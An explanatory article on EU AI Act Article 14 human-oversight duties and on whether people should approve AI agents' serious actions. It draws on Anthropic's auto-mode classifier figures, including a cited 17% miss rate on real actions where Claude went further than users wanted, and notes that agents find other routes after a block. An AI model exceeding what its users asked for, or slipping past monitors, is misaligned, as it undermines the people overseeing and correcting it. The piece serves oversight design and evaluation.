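
Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. An ordinary chatbot or coding agent isn't covered unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article specifically mentions that they should be able to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

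An activation monitor could help a provider meet these requirements by giving the overseer a reason to use the stop button, which a log read two months later would not do. The Act originally applied the requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Each provider's deadline depends on the final amendment.

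### Should a person have to approve serious actions?

Many people think a human should review these decisions. A person can be held responsible for a decision, and often knows things about the situation that an automatic monitor can't detect. Kok Tin Gan, who heads the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, says in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that control over AI increasingly depends on governing what agents are allowed to do, including "which actions require approval". Automatic checks also make serious mistakes. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully reviewing every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

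Critics of routine approval reply that it gives only the appearance of oversight. A company can point to a person who clicked "approve", even if that person would have approved any command. This can be worse than having no reviewer, because an operator who believes a person is checking may leave out an automatic safeguard. The trial supports this view quite strongly for routine requests.

The disagreement is largely about how often a person has to review an action. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. A developer who had to approve every action would review all 10,000. If only blocked actions needed review, the developer would see about 40, plus the dangerous ones the classifier correctly blocked, and could spend a few minutes on each. Auto mode requires review even less often, because the agent usually finds a safer way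 to continue after a block.

A classifier shouldn't be the only way actions reach a reviewer, since any it wrongly scored as safe would go ahead unreviewed. The operator can also require approval for a short list of actions, whatever the monitor's score, such as payments, messages to the authorities and deleting data that has no backup. The list has to stay short, or approval requests will become routine again.

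Anthropic's trial did not test people on rare, well-prepared requests, so we don't know how much better reviewers would do on those. An operator can find out by planting dangerous requests, with their commands disabled, among the real ones. If reviewers approve most of the planted requests, the operator should block that kind of action automatically and stop counting the approval step as a safeguard.
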